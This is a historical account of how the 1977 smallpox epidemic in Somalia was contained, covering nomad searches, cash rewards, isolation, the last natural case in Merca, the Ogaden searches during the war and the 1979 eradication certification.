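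Two days was quick for a government that had argued with the WHO for ten weeks the previous winter over the terms of a search. The condition also meant that Somalia could not have had this help earlier, since it could hardly ask for aid against an epidemic it was hiding.

The relief office issued its appeal on 27 May. Within a week Canada, four European countries and the League of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies gave about $400,000 in cash and goods, and the total later reached $459,750. William Foege, the director of the US Center for Disease Control, was at the Assembly and offered five epidemiologists for three months.

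Two airlines that normally served Somalia had stopped carrying cargo there for fear of war, so Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom organised an airlift. Between 4 and 14 June, four flights delivered 16 vehicles and tons of camping equipment, radios, tyres and spare parts. The vehicles came from stocks that UNICEF, the British government and the League already held. The five Americans landed on 8 June. The next day the French government flew in three teams with two vehicles, and four people from the British charity Oxfam followed later in the month.

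By mid-June the programme had more than 3,000 national staff, 23 WHO epidemiologists and 52 vehicles, according to *Somalia and Djibouti*. The airlift explains only part of this growth, because the field staff had already risen from 138 in March to 1,694 in May, before the first relief flight, and most were local recruits. Foreign aid mattered more for what Somalia could not find within weeks, above all vehicles and people experienced in ending outbreaks.

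### Party officials, clans and the ban on radios

Two veterans of the WHO's campaigns in Asia, Zdenek Jezek and Bohumir Kriz, arrived in Mogadishu on 10 May. Jezek led the WHO's side of the campaign, and Kriz took charge in Bay, the worst-affected region. On 21 May the government agreed to a detailed plan for the ten southern regions. It trained 16 health assistants as regional epidemiologists, opened an office in each affected district, and assigned all the health staff it could to search for cases and vaccinate everyone within 5 to 10 kilometres of an outbreak.

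Somalia also had a political organisation that reached every district, which Ethiopia lacked in its worst areas. The Somali Revolutionary Socialist Party, less than a year old, directed the administration of the country's 16 regions and 83 districts. Its regional secretaries worked with the WHO's epidemiologists and mobilised party workers, and the national organisations for women, workers and young people offered help. From June the Minister of Health attended a monthly meeting of all senior staff, and Arita flew in from Geneva for each one.

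Support from the capital did not settle local rivalries. When Hanson took over Gedo, a region on the Kenyan and Ethiopian borders, he found that his Somali counterpart had hired mostly young, literate women as searchers. Hanson thought they could not work in thorn bush in long dresses. While his counterpart was away having a car repaired, Hanson replaced them with young camel herders who could not read, and simplified the search form so they only had to tick off the places they visited. The hospital doctor helped him hire the herders and chose them mainly from the doctor's own clan. Hanson then lost his room in the regional guest house, without explanation. Weeks later his driver told him that the regional commissioner belonged to a different clan.

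The herders knew the country much better than the dismissed women did, but female searchers might have learned more from the nomads at market. Kriz noticed that these nomads were often women, and that they usually avoided giving the searchers any information.

The government let the teams travel anywhere and gave them enough petrol, but it forbade them to use radios, including those the airlift had brought. The Somali army was about to invade the Ogaden. Field staff had great difficulty communicating with Mogadishu, whereas Ethiopia's programme had linked its provinces by radio since 1972.

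The vehicles also needed constant repair. Rodney Hatfield, a WHO administrator who had worked in India and Bangladesh, came to run the fleet. Spare parts were scarce until staff found a large stock in the Mogadishu customs office, where some had sat for three years. The thorn scrub caused so many punctures that the programme ordered ten-ply truck tyres. Hatfield calculated that maintenance cost $70 per 1,000 kilometres for the first 48,000 kilometres and $120 after that. Over 100,000 kilometres, maintenance cost almost as much as the vehicle.

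### Searching for nomads

The plan called for a complete search twice a month in badly infected areas, once a month in areas with fewer cases, and every other month where there seemed to be no smallpox. In settled areas, one worker could visit 50 to 100 houses a day with the WHO's recognition card and ask at schools, markets and tea-shops.

But half the people in the south were nomads. Heavy rains from March to June that year washed away roads and left large marshes. Searchers had to carry tents, food and drinking water. They travelled at least in pairs and built a thorn barricade around their camp each night to keep out wild animals.

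They also had no good maps. In Gedo, Hanson's team made its own with the help of a few camel herders, who had a name for every large tree, rock and hill. The herders could point out the direction from a given hill to a given tree and estimate how long the walk would take. The map was rough, but the team could use it to assign areas to searchers.

At first the programme assigned a literate health worker and a nomad who knew the ground to each area of 10 to 15 square kilometres. They searched for camps by asking in the villages, looking for smoke from morning fires, and following tracks and fresh dung. Supervisors found this hard to check, because a pair that reported no camps might have searched an empty area, missed a camp, or never visited the area.

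Staff called the next method "drop and move". A vehicle left pairs of searchers at points along a road, and each pair walked 50 to 150 kilometres across the desert to a known landmark, questioning every group of nomads on the way. At the expected 15 to 20 kilometres a day, this took about three to ten days. A pair's arrival at the landmark was good evidence that they had crossed the area, but it did not show whether they had looked for camps away from their route.

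With more staff, the programme could use a "criss-cross" search. Over three to five days, several pairs of searchers walked between landmarks, usually villages, on routes that crossed. More than one pair visited each landmark, on different days, so the pairs could check each other's work and had a second chance to meet groups that had moved.

Kriz reported that it was also useful for searchers to give the head of each nomadic group a small recognition card marked with the place and date, so that a later team could see when and where the group had last been visited. He also found that the best source of information depended on the area. Where nomads stayed for long periods, village headmen and shopkeepers usually knew how many were nearby and where. In the dry-season grazing areas there were few villagers to ask, and watchmen at water-holes helped only if water-holes were scarce.

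None of these methods guarded against a wrong diagnosis. Hanson once walked for 11 hours through the night to see some children with a rash, who turned out to have chickenpox. Near Baardheere, his predecessor had mistaken smallpox for chickenpox and left it to spread.

### The reward

In many areas the search teams found only a minority of the outbreaks. People seeking the reward of 200 shillings reported two-thirds. In the spring, by contrast, villagers were hiding patients, and El Sid had to drive his car into the mud to see them. The reward equalled 40 days' pay for guarding a smallpox patient, and Hanson's herders used it to buy young camels. By late August, surveys showed that 77 per cent of settled people and 70 per cent of nomads knew about the reward.

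Khan and colleagues write that the programme paid only for the first case in an outbreak, and only if someone reported it within six weeks of the rash. The health worker who verified the case also received 200 shillings, which gave staff a reason to report cases instead of hiding them.

They also state that the programme paid the reward only after a laboratory had confirmed smallpox, which is hard to reconcile with the test results. Laboratories found the virus in 265 specimens in 1977, while staff recorded 947 outbreaks. If the reward prompted reports of close to two-thirds of these outbreaks, the programme must often have paid based on an epidemiologist's diagnosis.

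According to Khan and colleagues, the reward had less effect among highly mobile nomads. The nomads' share of outbreaks rose from half in April to three-quarters in June and more than 90 per cent in July, so searches on foot probably became more important as the epidemic shrank.

### The dispute over vaccinating during searches

Somali and WHO staff often debated whether the search teams should also vaccinate. Few nomads were immune, so at first every team offered vaccine to the people it met. Most accepted it readily, but in some areas nomads fled into the bush when the teams came, so the teams could not examine them for smallpox. Staff in some areas therefore stopped vaccinating except where they found an outbreak.

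Concentrating on outbreaks had worked in West Africa and Asia, but it required staff to find infected places fairly quickly, which was difficult among nomads. The programme eventually decided to vaccinate wherever it searched, hoping that higher immunity would slow or stop undetected chains of infection.

Surveys of vaccination scars in the south indicated that at least 70 per cent of people were immune by August and at least 90 per cent by September. Such a rise was possible, since the programme recorded 995,000 vaccinations during 1977 and about 1.5 million people lived in the most populated parts of the south. But the scar survey of October 1976 had probably overstated immunity among nomads, and surveyors in 1977 would have missed many of the people who ran away from vaccinators, so the true figure may well have been below 90 per cent.

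### The dispute over isolation

There was also serious disagreement about where to isolate patients. Somali health workers had traditionally sent them to camps up to 100 kilometres from their homes. Adults, particularly nomads, often objected to this, and their families hid cases from the searchers to avoid it.

The early camps did a lot of harm. Few provided adequate food or shelter, and patients who felt well walked out past the guards while still infectious. Staff were also careless about vaccinating relatives who came with the patients and people who had some other skin infection. People without smallpox could therefore catch it in the camp and carry it home.

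In Asia, staff had isolated patients in their own houses. They could do the same in Somali villages by listing and vaccinating all the residents and leaving a team there until the patient recovered. The team vaccinated visitors and kept searching the surrounding area. Isolating patients was much harder among nomads, who moved every week or two and customarily visited the sick.

Foster and Deria studied which arrangement nomads would accept and settled on the *haro*, a ring of thorn bushes that herders normally built to protect their animals at night. A haro for a smallpox patient was 10 to 20 metres across, with a simple shelter and a latrine inside. The programme paid the patient five shillings ($0.80) a day to stay there. It also paid two to four members of the group five shillings a day each to build the haro, keep visitors out, bring food and water, and vaccinate everyone in the camp.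 These payments came to at most $4 a day. If the group moved, a surveillance worker went with them to look for new cases and make sure anyone they met was vaccinated.

The haro dealt with the main reasons for hiding patients, since nobody had to leave the group and the family earned some money. It still depended on guards being willing to turn away their own relatives. Most areas adopted it, but some kept and improved their camps. Patients cooperated more willingly if they received new clothes when they left, which also advertised the camps and allowed staff to burn the old clothes.

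Staff still sent some patients long distances. On 12 October a vehicle took two people from a nomad group to a camp near the port of Merca, about 90 kilometres away. On the way they met Ali Maow Maalin, who became the last person to catch smallpox naturally.

### The course of the epidemic

The figures in *Somalia and Djibouti* show how quickly the epidemic rose and fell. The table lists cases by the month staff reported them, and outbreaks by the month the first patient fell ill. It omits a few outbreaks without usable dates.

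| Month, 1977 | Field staff | Cases reported | Outbreaks beginning | Of these, 14 days or less from first case to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 381 | 157 | 130 | 62 |
| May | 1,694 | 636 | 267 | 145 |
| June | 3,301 | 1,388 | 272 | 208 |
| July | 2,567 | 672 | 128 | 104 |
| August | 2,551 | 220 | 34 | 26 |
| September | 2,081 | 118 | 6 | 2 |
| October | 1,676 | 27 | 4 | 4 |

Hanson dates the peak to the middle of July, but the monthly totals were highest in June. Some of the increase before then was due to the reward and better searching. The number of new outbreaks hardly changed between May and June, although staff were looking much harder, so the spread from group to group had probably stopped growing by June. Reports also lagged behind infections. Only six outbreaks began in September, so most of the 118 cases reported that month came from older outbreaks.

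Staff recorded 13 deaths among the year's 3,229 patients, a fatality rate of 0.4 per cent. Six of the dead were babies less than a month old, and another had been infected before birth. Four were children aged one to six, and the other two were a man of 49 and a woman of 90. None of the 13 had been vaccinated.

The history repeatedly places the last case, on 26 October, 141 days after the emergency began, but the interval from the official declaration on 18 May is 161 days. A count of 141 days would start on 7 June, in the middle of the airlift and a day before the American epidemiologists arrived, so someone might have counted from the arrival of the aid. However, the chapter never gives 7 June as a starting date, and in one place it specifically counts from the declaration. A copying error is the simpler explanation, since the two numbers differ by a single digit.

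### Why the epidemic ended

The epidemic was worst around southern Bakool and Baidoa, where recorded cases amounted to about 4 per cent of the population. Even if staff had missed four out of every five cases, 80 per cent of the people there would have escaped the disease. The region as a whole therefore did not run short of susceptible people, though individual camps may have.

The weather may have helped. Cases increased when the March rains set the nomads moving, and fell steeply in July, after the rains had ended. But the weather cannot be the whole explanation, because heavy rain returned in the autumn without causing a new epidemic. The autumn rain did make searching harder. CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978) reports that vehicles could hardly move in October and November and searches of some areas were incomplete. But a large new epidemic would have been obvious by the following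 spring.

The best evidence that the campaign itself worked is that outbreaks became shorter. Of those that began in April, 48 per cent lasted 14 days or less from first case to last, too short for more than about one round of infection. This proportion rose to 54 per cent in May, 76 per cent in June and 81 per cent in July. Over the same period the virus moved into smaller communities. Places with fewer than 100 people made up 24 per cent of newly infected places in April and 71 per cent in July. Small groups have fewer people to infect, which would limit the number of cases, but smallpox had lasted for five months in some of them earlier in the year.

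The share of outbreaks with only one case gives a rough idea of how far transmission fell. If the number of people each patient infects varies at random around an average of one, about 37 per cent of patients infect nobody. In April and May, a third of the outbreaks had a single case, which would correspond to an average of about 1.1. The share rose to 46 per cent in June and 60 per cent in July, which would correspond to averages of about 0.8 and 0.5. These estimates are crude because they leave out anyone the patient infected in another group, and because better searching would also have found more single cases.

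Isolation alone probably did not cause this fall. Patients were most infectious early in the illness, usually before health workers detected them. By the time a group had built a haro, its first patient had probably infected most of the people he or she would infect. The haro was more useful for stopping those people from infecting others.

More likely, so many first patients infected nobody because the people around them were already immune. Each time staff vaccinated everyone within 5 to 10 kilometres of an outbreak, they covered about 80 to 300 square kilometres. In districts with dozens of outbreaks, these areas would have overlapped, and containment would have come close to mass vaccination. The search teams vaccinated still more people. Nobody measured immunity in June or July, when cases began to fall, so it is impossible to say how much each kind of vaccination contributed. The high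 immunity found in September came too late to explain the fall, but it probably helped prevent another epidemic when the nomads began moving again.

The line list that Khan and colleagues transcribed could help test this. It gives dates of rash and detection for most patients, so researchers could compare outbreaks that staff found early with those found late. If early discovery made little difference to the size of the next round of cases, prior vaccination would be the better explanation.

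### The Ogaden and the October rains

The campaign could still have failed if smallpox had survived on the Ethiopian side of the border. Between April and June, Ethiopian staff investigated 168 rumours of cases in the Ogaden, 32 of which came from their Somali counterparts. More than half were obviously chickenpox or some other skin disease, and laboratories found no smallpox virus in any of the specimens.

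In July the Somali army occupied most of the Ogaden, which ended the Ethiopian searches there. The army also kept out Somali health staff and WHO epidemiologists, so for nearly two months nobody looked for smallpox in the area. In late August WHO and Somali staff set up five posts along the border and began sending local searchers across on foot. The war also affected the work inside Somalia, where aircraft bombed the bridge beside a guest house where Hanson had stayed, and the army in Gedo called up the young men he had been using as searchers.

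At the end of September the programme knew of 29 infected villages in Somalia, 21 of them with active cases. Rain again kept vehicles off many of the roads, but the programme had enough staff to continue on foot and with camels and donkeys. Between 1 and 23 October they found five more outbreaks, three of them with a single case each. The last of these patients fell ill on 18 October.

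## The last case in Merca and the proof that transmission had ended, 1977 to 1980

On 31 October 1977 smallpox staff in Merca, a Somali port of 30,000 people, recorded another outbreak. The patient was Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old cook at the town's hospital. Almost all recent patients had belonged to small groups of herders with few outside contacts, but Maalin had been ill for more than a week among friends, neighbours and hospital patients.

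### How Maalin caught smallpox and went unnoticed

On the night of 12 October, a vehicle carrying two patients from a nomad group to the isolation camp near Merca stopped at the hospital for directions. Maalin offered to go with them to the smallpox office, about 100 metres away. One patient, a six-year-old girl, was severely ill and died two days later. *The world's last endemic case of smallpox* (Deria, Jezek and colleagues, 1980) puts Maalin's contact with the patients at no more than 15 minutes.

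Maalin felt feverish on 22 October and went home, to a crowded neighbourhood 200 metres from the hospital. Many people visited him there over the next three days. On 25 October the hospital admitted him with suspected malaria. He had more visitors, walked freely around the building and went outside the compound to collect his pay. A rash appeared on the evening of 26 October. Hospital staff took it for chickenpox and sent him home the next day, where people kept visiting him. By 29 October he suspected he had smallpox, but he did not tell the authorities because he feared being sent to the isolation camp. A male nurse reported him on 30 October, and the smallpox staff confirmed the diagnosis and sent him to the camp.

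Maalin should already have been immune, because he had worked for the eradication programme as a temporary vaccinator and then at a hospital, but he had never been successfully vaccinated. According to Deria and colleagues, the staff who followed up the two patients also failed to identify him as a contact. The published accounts do not explain why. He belonged neither to the patients' group nor to the team that moved them, and anyone describing the journey could easily have left out a short stop for directions. If staff had listed him the next day, they could have vaccinated him at once and isolated him when his fever began.

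### Containment in Merca

The hospital stopped admitting patients, and police guarded it day and night. Staff vaccinated everyone inside and kept the existing patients in quarantine. Teams of two smallpox workers, a policeman and a local political leader listed and vaccinated everyone in the 50 houses around Maalin's home, and later in all 792 houses of his ward. At checkpoints on the road and on three footpaths, staff vaccinated people entering or leaving the town. They had vaccinated 54,777 people by 14 November, nearly twice the population of Merca, so the total must include many travellers or repeat vaccinations.

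The staff identified 91 people who had met Maalin face to face while he was ill. Of these, 58 had been successfully vaccinated within the past three years and 21 longer ago, while 12 had no vaccination scar. Six of the 12 worked at the hospital, so the vaccinators had missed other employees besides Maalin. The staff reached almost all the contacts within 24 hours, although some lived as far as 120 kilometres away. They vaccinated the contacts and took their temperatures every day for 18 days. Five developed a fever and stayed isolated at home, but none had a rash.

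Another 70 people had been in the hospital at the same time as Maalin but did not remember seeing him. All had been vaccinated before, and none fell ill. The two groups make up the 161 contacts that Deria and colleagues report.

The list was certainly incomplete. *Somalia and Djibouti* estimates that Maalin met tens and perhaps hundreds of people face to face, and he could name only some of them. So the staff also searched the whole town every week for six weeks, and the surrounding region house to house every month for five months. They found no other cases.

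Earlier vaccination of 79 of Maalin's 91 known contacts probably did more than fast containment to prevent him from infecting anyone. He spent most of his most infectious period in hospital, days before anyone vaccinated his contacts in response to his case. Chance may have helped too, since many patients with variola minor infected nobody even where few people were immune.

On 29 December, after a nationwide search, the programme removed Merca, the last remaining entry, from its list of active outbreaks. Maalin recovered and many years later worked in the campaign against polio.

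### The Ogaden before and after the invasion

Showing that smallpox had gone from the Ogaden was much harder. The desert covered about 200,000 square kilometres and had 1.4 million people. Herders could easily have carried the virus there from southern Somalia during the 1977 epidemic.

Early that year the Ethiopian programme assigned four WHO epidemiologists to the region, but they could do little outside the main towns because of the fighting. In April gunmen kidnapped William Waugh, one of the programme's helicopter pilots, near Gode and held him for ransom. In May Claudio do Amaral, a WHO epidemiologist, went too close to the border while checking a rumour and was held in Somalia for two days. Guerrillas kidnapped him in June, and a week later he turned up in Hargeisa, in northern Somalia.

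The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, based in Addis Ababa, cabled the WHO that its epidemiologists were taking unacceptable risks. Isao Arita, who had succeeded Henderson as head of the smallpox programme, flew in to meet the commission's security officials. They agreed that withdrawing the epidemiologists would end the search, so they kept a minimal programme and planned an emergency evacuation. In the last two weeks of July the Somali army overran the region, and the WHO staff had to leave.

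The Ethiopian searches up to June had found no smallpox. This was reassuring about the places staff could reach but weak evidence about the nomads' camps. The gap of almost two months after the invasion was long enough for three or four rounds of infection.

Health officials from the region met in Nairobi again from 26 to 28 September. Ethiopia sent a delegation even though Somalia was occupying part of its territory, and the Ethiopians exchanged information on their searches with the Somalis and the other delegates. The countries agreed to search harder and collect more specimens for another 12 months. They would pay special attention to displaced people and to remote areas where earlier searches might have been incomplete.

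They also agreed on precautions for the pilgrimage to Mecca in November and December, which had worried the World Health Assembly in May. Saudi health staff vaccinated every Somali pilgrim on arrival, and Somalia sent surveillance teams with its pilgrims. Ehsan Shafa of the WHO spent five weeks in Saudi Arabia supervising the checks. Laboratories tested 22 specimens from people with fever and a rash, and none contained the smallpox virus.

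Since Ethiopian staff could not enter the Ogaden, they searched and vaccinated in a belt along its edge, from Djibouti to the Kenyan border. Between September and December they visited almost every farmers' association there, investigated 348 suspected cases and sent 272 specimens to laboratories. In northern Kenya, 189 searchers followed up 242 rumours. The only three they could not check came from the Ethiopian side of the border. The searchers found no smallpox in either country.

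### Searching from the border posts

Arita tried and failed to arrange a search inside the Ogaden through the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was treating wounded soldiers there. WHO and Somali staff then decided to ask the Western Somalia Liberation Front for access and to run the search from posts along the border. *Somalia and Djibouti* counts five posts, while *The Completion of Global Certification* names four: Hargeisa, Ferfer, Yet and Dolo. Both chapters list the same five WHO epidemiologists, including Bert van Ramshorst.

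At first the epidemiologists could not cross the border, so they hired people who had searched the area for the Ethiopian programme and stayed after the invasion. These workers knew the area, and the epidemiologists had maps from the earlier searches. Working mostly on foot, 143 searchers visited 599 villages and 383 watering places. They put up posters about the reward and took specimens from people with fever and a rash.

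The epidemiologists needed to know whether the searchers had gone where they said. Each searcher kept a daily log-book of the places he visited and the patients he saw, and other staff checked the entries. Sometimes the searchers also left a coded smallpox recognition card in every village, and a second group later collected them. A card proved that someone had been to the village, but not that he had asked everyone about smallpox.

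The searchers also had a reason to exaggerate. They had received no pay since the Ethiopian programme stopped, and some thought they would keep their new jobs only if they had rumours to investigate. Reports of possible smallpox kept arriving all winter, and *Somalia and Djibouti* gives 410 rumours between August 1977 and February 1978. *The Completion of Global Certification* gives 219, probably because it counts only the period before WHO epidemiologists entered the Ogaden.

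Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on the searchers' honesty. Laboratories found no smallpox virus in the 151 specimens they received, but the electron microscope showed a few particles of some poxvirus in four of them. Two of the four grew vaccinia, the virus used in the vaccine. Searchers had been using old vaccination needles to loosen patients' scabs, which explained the contamination.

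The other two specimens grew nothing. A WHO epidemiologist investigated one of the patients and concluded that the illness was definitely not smallpox. Nobody could find the other patient, whose specimen came in July 1977 from El Kere, the district that included Dimo. Contamination probably explains this specimen too, but the test did not prove it. Staff relied on later searches of El Kere, which continued until March 1978 and found no smallpox. If the patient had smallpox, the chain of infection had apparently died out.

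In November 1977 a messenger told Arita that the Western Somalia Liberation Front would let WHO staff work in the Ogaden. Diplomatic restrictions still barred them from entering officially, but they went anyway. Mohamed El Naggar, an Egyptian epidemiologist whom many local people already knew, began in El Kere and Borena. Both districts had long borders with the part of Somalia where smallpox had lasted until October, and they accounted for 11 of the 12 rumours that no WHO epidemiologist had yet investigated.

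El Naggar's 20 searchers visited 33,000 houses and 300 Koranic schools. An independent check found that they had reached 94.6 per cent of the houses, and that 51 per cent of households knew about the reward. In January 1978 Rabie Khattab took over and extended the search to two more districts. His searchers visited 20,000 houses and 700 schools and, like El Naggar's, found no smallpox.

Ethiopian troops retook the main towns in March 1978, which ended the search from Somalia. The Ethiopian programme resumed work, but guerrilla attacks prevented normal surveillance in much of the countryside.

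Many people fled into Somalia, where staff examined 12,822 refugees in 12 camps and found none who had seen smallpox since 1974. But the Ogaden had known outbreaks as late as August 1976, so the refugees either came from other parts of the desert or had not heard about them. A survey that missed these outbreaks could also have missed small ones in 1977.

### Why the WHO waited two years

In 1967 a WHO scientific group decided that a country with active surveillance should go at least two years without a case before experts could consider it free of smallpox. A 1962 rule had required three years without a case after the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme. *The Certification of Eradication*, the WHO history's chapter on how the checks were designed, says that the two-year period was arbitrary and that the group adopted it without much discussion.

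The reasoning behind a waiting period was sound, though, because the virus could survive only by constantly infecting new people. At 16 days per generation, a hidden chain of infection would need about 45 generations to last two years. The longest of the five outbreaks in small Somali groups lasted 163 days. Even if every outbreak lasted that long, the chain would have had to pass through four or five such groups in succession without anyone reporting it.

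Experience in other countries also suggested that two years was enough. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff had discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had ended. Once India and its neighbours were free of smallpox, WHO staff believed one year would be enough in countries that had maintained active surveillance, but they kept the two-year rule to be safe.

Without good surveillance, smallpox could persist and die out without health staff noticing, as it did in Malawi. The country reported its last case in December 1969, but in 1972 a WHO epidemiologist found 48 people with pockmarks in a remote area who had caught the disease between April 1970 and February 1971, according to *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, another chapter of the WHO history. Transmission had therefore continued for up to 14 months after the last reported case, so a year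 without reported cases would not have been enough to show that it had ended.

The Ogaden did not fully meet the condition of active surveillance either, because of gaps in the searches. But by October 1979 more than three years had passed since its last known case, in Dimo. A surviving chain of transmission would have gone through about 70 generations by then.

The WHO spent $3.9 million on smallpox in Somalia in 1978 and 1979, when there were no cases, compared with $2.2 million during the epidemic year of 1977.

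### Testing for chickenpox instead of counting scars

In most of Africa and Asia, staff could look for missed outbreaks by checking children's faces for pockmarks. Variola major left lasting marks on about 70 per cent of survivors in Asia, and villagers usually remembered when a child had been ill. If no child born after the last known case had pockmarks, this was strong evidence that the disease had gone.

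Variola minor left far fewer scars. When Zdenek Jezek and a colleague re-examined Somali patients a year after they recovered, only 7 per cent had five or more facial pockmarks, the number that investigators treated as a sign of smallpox. At that rate, an outbreak of 20 people would have a 23 per cent chance of leaving nobody with recognisable scars. An Asian outbreak of the same size would typically leave about 14 scarred survivors. The programmes in Ethiopia and Somalia therefore did not use pockmark surveys.

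They looked for chickenpox instead. Health workers often confused it with variola minor, as the hospital staff in Merca had, so a system that found most chickenpox cases would probably find smallpox too. Laboratory tests could then catch a wrong diagnosis. According to Khan and colleagues, the rules in Somalia required specimens from smallpox and chickenpox patients, particularly unvaccinated ones, and from anyone who had died with a fever and rash.

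In 1978 and the first nine months of 1979, Somali staff investigated 31,199 cases of fever with a rash. Over those two years laboratories tested 6,671 specimens from Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, and none contained the smallpox virus.

The laboratories could confirm chickenpox in only a minority of specimens. About a quarter of those from Ethiopia contained particles of herpesvirus, the family that includes the chickenpox virus. Chickenpox virus particles are fragile and often broke up on the journey from the field. Poxvirus particles are much sturdier and nearly always showed up in specimens from smallpox patients, so the remaining specimens were unlikely to be smallpox.

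In 1978 the World Health Assembly also offered $1,000 to the first person anywhere to report a case of smallpox that had spread from person to person. The idea came from a third meeting in Nairobi, in April 1978. Many people reported suspected cases, including some in France and the United States, but nobody collected the reward.

### What repeated searches could prove

Somalia kept most of its smallpox staff and opened an office in every region and district. Its teams searched the country six times in 1978 and, by one count, three times in 1979. Assessors then visited a sample of households. In four rounds of interviews between July 1978 and June 1979, 67 to 76 per cent of nomadic households said they had seen a searcher.

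If each search has a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular outbreak, and missing it once does not make missing it again more likely, the chance that n searches all miss it is 0.3ⁿ, which falls quickly as n increases.

The result is very different if searchers never reach some groups. Suppose 5 per cent of groups camp where no team goes. For the average to remain 70 per cent, each search must find about 74 per cent of outbreaks in the other groups. The chance of missing an outbreak in a randomly chosen group after n searches is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263ⁿ, which cannot fall below 5 per cent however many times teams search.

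| Number of searches | Chance of missing an outbreak if every group can be reached | Chance if 5% of groups are never reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 5.03% |

These are illustrations, not estimates for Somalia. A household that had seen a searcher might still have hidden a patient, and the interviews did not show whether the same families were missed every time.

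Ethiopia had this problem in 1977. Its teams were supposed to visit every farmers' association in their areas four times a year. They visited many several times but did not visit 14 per cent at all. In June 1978 two outside experts, Keith Dumbell and P. N. Shrestha, reviewed the work. As a result, the government and the WHO replaced the repeated partial searches with a single thorough one. Between November 1978 and April 1979 the teams visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations. They investigated 7,260 cases of fever with a rash and found no smallpox.

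Some remote places needed a separate search. Gambella, near the Sudanese border, had been searched only once, in 1972, by an Ethiopian surveillance worker and a Peace Corps volunteer who walked about 290 kilometres. In March and April 1978 do Amaral and about 60 staff returned with helicopters and boats. They visited two-thirds of the houses. The rest were abandoned because the people had moved to the river, so the searchers walked along the bank to look for them. They tested 30 specimens and found no smallpox.

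Where war closed an area, repeating a search from the same side would have missed the same people. The searches from Somalia, in the belt in Ethiopia, in Kenya and in the refugee camps were more useful because each could reach people the others missed. Herders left the Ogaden in several directions, so a chain of infection that lasted for years would probably have followed them into at least one of the searched areas. The laboratory tests mattered so much because all these searches could still have failed if workers everywhere mistook smallpox for chickenpox.

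### The commissions

WHO staff thought governments would not stop vaccinating on the word of the people who had run the campaign. From 1973 they therefore asked international commissions of outside experts to judge whether each region was free of smallpox.

At the Brazilian government's insistence, Brazil's own secretary of public health chaired the first commission, for South America, although Brazil was the main country under review. The members examined the records superficially and recommended that routine vaccination continue. For Indonesia, in 1974, the WHO chose an outside chairman and invited members from neighbouring countries, which would suffer most from a mistake. Two members were openly sceptical at the start, and one of them thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. WHO staff welcomed their scepticism because other countries would find the verdict more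 convincing if sceptics had agreed to it.

A commission could examine only a tiny part of a population in three or four weeks, so its members checked whether the country's own surveillance would have found smallpox if it had been there. They read the national report, chose which districts and villages to visit, questioned health workers and compared their answers with the records. They could then accept that transmission had ended or say what more they needed.

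In April 1979 seven experts made a preliminary visit to 70 of Ethiopia's 102 districts, mainly in the highlands. This allowed the final commission to concentrate on critical areas of the Ogaden, using a plane and helicopters. In October four commissions, with 20 members in all, visited Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia at the same time. Each concluded that the country it visited had been free of smallpox for at least two years.

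The commissions were not fully independent of the campaign. The WHO had chosen 26 October 1979, exactly two years after Maalin's rash appeared, as a target date for the announcement, and had made arrangements with the world's media before the commissions finished. Wilfred Koinange, who helped to prepare Kenya's case, also sat on the Global Commission, which would judge the evidence worldwide. A commission that found a serious problem in October would have been under pressure not to disrupt the announcement. However, the 1978 decision to change Ethiopia's search shows that outside experts' criticism of the evidence had already had an effect.

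### Doubts about the Ogaden report

The most important document about the Ogaden was a detailed report on the searches during the Somali occupation. It was politically sensitive because it described work in Ethiopian territory controlled by a foreign army and a guerrilla movement. As late as October 1979, only a few people were allowed to see it. Some experts who had read only the public information asked how the commission could be sure the Ogaden was free of smallpox.

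The question was reasonable because the public record had a large gap at the place and time where smallpox was most likely to have survived. Searches had taken place during the occupation, and the commission for Ethiopia could use the restricted report on them, which *Somalia and Djibouti* calls invaluable to its work. But this could not satisfy people outside the commission, who had to trust its judgement without being allowed to read the evidence.

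The WHO history later published the main findings, which support the commission's conclusion. The evidence is strongest for El Kere and Borena, where independent assessors checked the house-to-house search, and weaker for districts that WHO epidemiologists could visit only briefly. The conclusion is also more credible because no smallpox emerged from the Ogaden in the years that followed, when hardly anyone born there would have been vaccinated.

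### The declarations of 1979 and 1980

On 26 October 1979, in Nairobi, the commissions announced that smallpox had been eradicated from the Horn of Africa. They recommended that all four countries stop vaccinating against it.

Maalin's was the last natural case, but two people caught smallpox after him. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, fell ill with smallpox connected with research at the university. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*. The Global Commission treated the outbreak like an importation into a country long free of smallpox, so the two-year wait did not restart. In *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, Arita and Breman (1979) warned that at least 12 laboratories still held the virus and that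 these stocks were a real danger to eradication.

After the announcement in Nairobi, only China and Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia) still lacked certification. The Global Commission accepted the evidence for both on 9 December 1979, and its members signed a statement that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, representing the WHO's 155 member states, unanimously accepted that conclusion.

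## Eradication campaigns in places governments do not control, from 1980 to today

Since 1980, health agencies have tried to eradicate two more human diseases worldwide: polio, a viral infection that can paralyse children, and Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch mainly from drinking water. Both campaigns have cut cases by more than 99 per cent, then spent years on a few places where their staff cannot work freely. In these places, the authorities refuse the campaign's measures, conceal the disease or do not control the area.

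### Refusal, concealment and absence of control

Before 1970, Ethiopia's Ministry of Health refused to take part in smallpox eradication, despite argument and diplomacy. An order from the Emperor, together with foreign funding for nearly all of the program, overcame the ministry's resistance, but many highland villagers still refused the vaccine.

In 1976 Somalia's government concealed its smallpox epidemic while trying hard to end it. Outsiders learned the truth from evidence that officials could not control, such as an outbreak in Kenya that nobody could link to the reported cases. The government became more open once disclosure became less damaging and more useful. The WHO's search teams agreed not to document past outbreaks, and in May 1977 Somalia had to declare a disaster to get disaster relief. The cash reward then gave ordinary people a reason to report cases.

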